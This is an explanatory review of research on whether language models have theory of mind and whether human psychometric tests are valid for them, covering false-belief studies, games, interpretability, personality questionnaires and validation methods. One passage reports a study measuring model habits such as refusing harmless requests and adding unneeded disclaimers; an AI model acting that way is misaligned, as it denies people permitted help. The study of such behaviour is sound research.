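In rock paper scissors, a model might correctly predict that its opponent will play rock and still fail to play paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call predicting what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind. Many of the open models they tested predicted well but had trouble adapting, even to partners with very simple strategies. We expect a person who makes the right prediction to act on it, so we can infer more from a person's correct predictions than from those of a system that may not reason consistently.

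In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played two games against computer opponents. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) earned an average of 18.5 points per round, much less than people. When it had to predict the employer's choice first, and its move then followed from that prediction, it earned 27.8, not significantly different from people. Evidently it could predict the employer's choices but made poor use of this ability when unprompted. The newer GPT-5 (August 2025) earned 26.6 without having to predict first, also not significantly different from people.

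In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average against every opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who had only three seconds per choice. The opponents also followed algorithms, so a player could beat them by learning their patterns, without attributing beliefs to them. Sohail and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by fitting mathematical models of different strategies to the choices. In the employee game, a strategy that anticipates how the opponent will react fitted both GPT-5 and people better than repeating choices that had worked. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy that best fitted GPT-5 differed from the one that best fitted people.

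*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally–Anne test. The test-taker had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, for instance by sending Sally out before moving her marble. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants.

Each task also had an ordinary question-and-answer version. GPT-5 failed this version for 102 of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, but it still carried out 74 of those 102 tasks successfully (73%). When it had answered the questions correctly, it succeeded in 82% of tasks. Its answers were therefore poor predictors of which tasks it could carry out, which is a weakness in predictive evidence, though here the written test underestimated the model at least as often as it overestimated it. The link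 was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded in 31% of tasks when it had failed the questions and 52% when it had answered them correctly.

Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success varied more than people's across settings such as a hospital and a hotel. This might mean that GPT-5 relied on associations with particular words, but chance alone could produce about as much variation with only 88 false-belief tasks per setting.

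### Inside the model

These studies all infer how a model works from its behaviour. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, instead intervened in the internal workings of open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A typical passage reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the real cup. The order of the two statements varied at random, so a model could not reliably succeed by repeating the last colour.

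A model turns each word into a long list of numbers and updates these numbers over many layers. Steele and colleagues searched for a small component of these numbers that controls the answer. They ran the model on one passage, replaced this component with the one from a run on another passage with a different colour, and changed nothing else. If the answer changed to the colour in the second passage, the component encoded the colour.

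Steele and colleagues found two components, which they call a slot and a router. The slot holds a colour, whether that colour is real or only what somebody believes it to be. When they identified the slot using only questions about belief, it controlled answers about reality about 90% as well. The router acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. When they copied the router for belief into a model that would have named the real colour, the model named the believed one in every case, and never the colour from the passage the router was copied from. When they removed the router from one model, OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 96% to zero.

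The models could also work out beliefs that the passage did not state. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, changing whom Carol saw changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Models with 3 billion parameters could not infer such beliefs reliably. The larger models used much the same slot for inferred beliefs as for stated ones.

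On these passages, the models do more than repeat a recent or prominent word. They keep a character's belief separate from the facts and use an identifiable internal state to choose between them. This is more direct evidence of how the models reach their answers than any test score, but it does not show that people do it the same way, which computation matching would require. The passages are short and formulaic, every answer is a colour, and the models never have to predict what Anna will do. The models are much smaller than GPT-5, so the findings may not apply to it.

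Steele and colleagues did not locate where a model works out what a character knows from what she has seen. GPT-4 seemed to miss this step in the stories with transparent containers, so a model could have both the slot and the router and still fail those stories.

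## Whether a test made for people can be carried over to a model

### Kosinski's dilemma

In the first version of his paper, Kosinski argued that if models pass the standard tests of theory of mind, then either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. In the second case, psychologists must re-examine decades of research that relied on the tests.

Ullman argues that a test can be a good measure for children and a poor one for a system that engineers built and trained in a completely different way. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, which he wrote with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa, illustrates this with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who touches her own forehead instead of the reflection presumably recognizes herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its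 arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we wouldn't have to conclude either that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for children.

The robot is an easy case because we know its program. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody wrote a rule for false-belief stories into GPT-4. Ullman therefore has to assume that training can produce right answers by a method children are unlikely to use. Results on the altered stories support this assumption for the models of 2022 and 2023. Kosinski has to assume that a pass indicates the same thing in a model as in a person, which is roughly measurement invariance, and he did not test for it.

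Kosinski's main argument for judging models by their behaviour comes from Alan Turing, who saw little practical value in distinguishing a machine that thinks from one that only acts as if it does. We can't observe other people's thoughts either, but we politely assume they have them. The best-known objection is John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. People outside believe he understands Chinese, but he is only manipulating symbols. Kosinski replies by imagining a copy of a Chinese speaker's brain in which each neuron is replaced by a tiny room, with an operator who follows rules for when to fire. The copy would presumably still understand Chinese, although none of the operators does.

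The example of a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain is a good reply to the claim that a system made of rule-following parts can never understand anything. But the copy would share the brain's workings as well as its answers, so we can't use the example to judge a system that matches people on 40 stories and may work quite differently inside.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that much of the disagreement comes from the word "have". They describe theory of mind as a mapping from what somebody does to what they are thinking:

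f(A) = M

A person observes an action A and infers a mental state M from it through a computation f. A model uses its own computation f′ to get from A to M′. Behaviour matching requires that M′ = M, and computation matching requires that f′ = f.

Some researchers use an even stricter definition, in which f is literally a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which people run in reverse to infer beliefs and desires from the actions they see. Psychologists have not settled whether even people do this. We might instead imagine what we would do in the other person's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states.

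Most studies that credit models with theory of mind compare the models' answers with people's, while most sceptical studies use altered stories to argue that models reach their answers differently. Both groups could therefore be right, but this does not resolve the whole disagreement. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, models did worse than people on the altered stories, so they also failed to match people's behaviour. Matching behaviour is an easy standard only when the stories are few and similar. The more varied the stories are, the harder it is to answer them all correctly with a shortcut.

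A different problem with computation matching is that nobody knows exactly what f is. Hu, Sosa and Ullman still prefer it because no list of tests could cover everything that theory of mind lets people do. They recommend benchmarks (standard sets of test items) that check whether a model applies a principle in a new setting. In one benchmark, AGENT, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The benchmark then tests whether the model expects a character to go through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

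### Scores that are too high or too low

A model's score can overstate its ability because of what Hu, Sosa and Ullman call "training away". Researchers find a story that a model gets wrong, the company trains on it, and the next version gets it right. Using Ullman's multiplication analogy, they compare this to a machine that adds an entry to its table after every mistake but never learns the general method. Writing new stories doesn't solve the problem for long, since a company can collect whatever testers type into its model. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend open models, which stay the same after release.

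General knowledge can inflate scores too. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away, a model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Kosinski's reversed stories help control for this, because the fork would start in the bedroom and a model that relied on where forks are usually kept would answer wrongly.

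Harder stories can have the opposite effect and understate the ability, because a model may fail at following a longer text or more characters rather than at reasoning about beliefs. Written stories also contain hints that a puppet show would not. Nobody acting out the popcorn story would point out that Sam can't taste what is in the bag, but a reader who is told this may suspect that Sam will have to rely on the label. One of Shapira and colleagues' altered stories introduces a misleading label with "Yet, confusingly", which suggests that somebody will be confused.

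Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that testers list what each task requires besides theory of mind, add controls for those demands, and give the same items to people. This won't always be enough, because changing a story so that a model can't rely on versions it saw in training often makes the story harder in other ways.

### An "ontological error"

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists choose a test's items and scoring by studying how a particular population answers, so the scores may mean something else, or nothing, outside that population.

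The worked example is a personality questionnaire item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait (λ in the earlier equation) was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in their answers to the item. When GPT-4 (June 2023) completed the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variation.

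The comparison is imperfect because a hundred runs of GPT-4 may be more like one person taking the test a hundred times than a hundred people taking it once. And one person's scores need not vary in the same way as scores across people. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a model as a population is disputable, and say that nobody can prove that models lack personality. Their evidence supports the claim that nobody has validated these tests for models, but "ontological error" sounds like a stronger claim.

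They want researchers to develop tests based on how models actually differ from each other. Anxiety might be irrelevant, and some useful traits might have no human equivalent. They don't propose a finished test, because researchers first have to decide whether a model is one test-taker or a population. Researchers also need to work out what a representative sample would be, when many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few originals, and how a test can stay valid when models change so quickly. But researchers can run experiments on models that they can't run on people, such as changing the training data and checking whether scores change as the theory predicts.

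### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have studied the structure of models' answers more closely in personality questionnaires than in false-belief tests. Most of these questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well statements describe them, usually from 1 to 5. Some statements are reversed, so agreeing with "I am introverted", for example, lowers the extraversion score.

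Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed with both an item and its opposite. To measure this, they flipped the scores of the reversed items, so that 5 became 1, and subtracted the average of these from the average of the ordinary items. Someone who answered 5 to everything would get 5 − 1 = 4, and someone who answered consistently would get about 0. The average among a million people was close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored about 1.5, far outside the normal human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but within the normal range.

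They then had each model complete another questionnaire as 100 different characters, each described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike." When people take this questionnaire, their answers separate fairly cleanly into five groups of items, one for each trait. No model's answers did, though GPT-4's came closest. Yet the models' average scores on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely the items on a scale agree, ranged from 0.70 to 0.94. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.70, so anyone who looked only at alpha would have thought that the questionnaire worked.

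Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They later expanded the study to 18 models and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, according to *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge). They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the items and five answer formats, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent took two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity. The model answered each item separately, without access to its other answers.

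For GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. This was about 0.5 higher than the correlations between different traits, which is discriminant as well as convergent evidence. Respondents that scored higher on agreeableness also scored lower on aggression, as people do. Models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions did badly, and the correlation for the largest Llama 2 was 0.00.

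Serapio-García and colleagues looked at the five-trait structure only in an exploratory analysis. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) tested OpenAI models for this structure. They expected to find it but did not.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also report good validity, though for a 13-item shopping survey instead of a personality test. The survey covers whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent will keep buying there. They ran it 500 times on each of four older models and gave it to 248 people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 met all of the study's criteria, and Llama 2 met most of them.

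One of these criteria was that the models' answers should relate to each other as people's do. Li and colleagues considered it met because usefulness and ease of use both predicted buying in every group. But ease of use had more weight than usefulness for people (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness had more weight for all four models (0.46 against 0.30 for GPT-4o). Testing for measurement invariance would be much stricter than checking that the weights have the same sign.

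### A trait or learned associations?

If a person says she is talkative and loves parties, we assume both answers come from the same disposition. A model could give matching answers because it has learned from text which statements go together. A good novelist could fill in both of Serapio-García and colleagues' questionnaires for 1,250 invented characters. The scores on the two questionnaires would probably correlate well, but we would learn very little from them about the novelist's own personality.

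Serapio-García and colleagues partly accept this. They call the personalities "synthetic" and suggest that the models succeed through the same mechanisms that help them understand language and follow instructions. Their results are good evidence that some models can portray a personality consistently, but they do not show that a model has a personality of its own. The assigned personality also affected the social media posts that a model wrote, so the portrayal has practical consequences.

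The method used by Li and colleagues made consistent answers more likely. Each run started with a random answer to a random question, and the model received all the previous answers as input whenever it gave a new one. After a 7 for "more enjoyable", it would naturally give a high number for "more interesting". All 13 items were worded positively, so a general tendency to choose high or low numbers would also have made the answers consistent.

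Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this kind of preference in 56 models, without giving them characters to play. They describe each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the scale, θ the trait, b a bias towards one end of the scale, and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. A stronger trait raises the answers to ordinary items and lowers the answers to reversed items, but a bias moves both in the same direction. The correlation ρ between respondents' average answers to the two kinds of item therefore shows how much of the variation comes from bias:

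share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

Among 20,993 people, ρ ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait, so bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between them. Among the models, ρ ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81–90%. The fewer reversed items a test had, the more reliable the models' answers looked, with a nearly perfect correlation across 29 personality and risk-taking tests (r = −0.95).

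Most of these were fairly small open models. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias, though still more than the average person. The result contradicts Serapio-García and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because their main questionnaire has nearly as many reversed items as ordinary ones, so a simple bias would largely cancel out. A model can also play different characters well even if models differ little in personality when nobody assigns them one.

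In false-belief tests, the true-belief controls do the same job as reversed items. Both only catch the tendencies that they were designed to catch.

### A questionnaire written for models

The questionnaires may fail because their items, such as those about going to parties, make little sense for a chatbot. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) makes this point as part of a wider argument. It compares the published findings on models with six features of human personality, including stability over time and influence on behaviour, and concludes that models do not fully meet any of them.

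Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried items that do suit chatbots, about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The test was excellent by the usual internal standards. The answers formed five factors, which reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor.

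Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of the responses for the same five qualities. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

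This is a problem for the idea of AI-specific tests, or at least for the hope that better test items would be enough. False-belief tests may be less vulnerable, because they require a model to work something out instead of describing itself. They still need evidence from outside the test, and in the study by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5's written answers did little to predict which beliefs it could bring about.

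### What validation would involve

Freiesleben proposes a procedure based on Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. Researchers would first write down what the ability consists of and how it should relate to other abilities. They would then build a test for each component and check that each test covers its component properly, agrees with independent tests of the same thing, and predicts performance in practice. Finally, they would compare the scores of many models with the expected relations and, if the two conflict, revise either the tests or the network.

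Freiesleben gives the example of reasoning, which in people is related to working memory and, he expects, largely independent of emotional intelligence. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either one of the tests would be bad or reasoning in models would not be related to memory as it is in people. We couldn't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because the methods for designing benchmarks are still immature.

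Unlike Sühr and colleagues, he would start from theories of human abilities. When people hear that a model can reason, they expect of it what they would expect of a person who can reason, so a test should check whether those expectations hold. He accepts that the network for models may turn out to be different.

For theory of mind, discriminant evidence would probably be the hardest to get, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. It would help if false-belief scores predicted how well a model adapts to a partner's knowledge, among models equally good at reading and logic. Borsboom would still object that even strong correlations don't show that the ability causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that we can usefully describe models in terms of abilities without settling whether those abilities exist inside them.

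Many studies have skipped a more basic check, for patterns in the test items that only a machine might exploit. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models. Almost all had checked their items for problems that a person would notice, but fewer than half had looked for these patterns. One way to find them is to train a simple program to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without the stories. If it does better than chance, the options contain clues to the answer.

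None of the studies that checked for shortcuts found models doing better than people. Soubki and Rambow conclude that the tests with high scores are easier, probably because of such shortcuts. That is plausible, but their survey is small and the studies differed in other ways. Researchers who check for shortcuts may also choose harder tasks or remove the items that models most often get right, and either would lower the scores even if the original items were sound.
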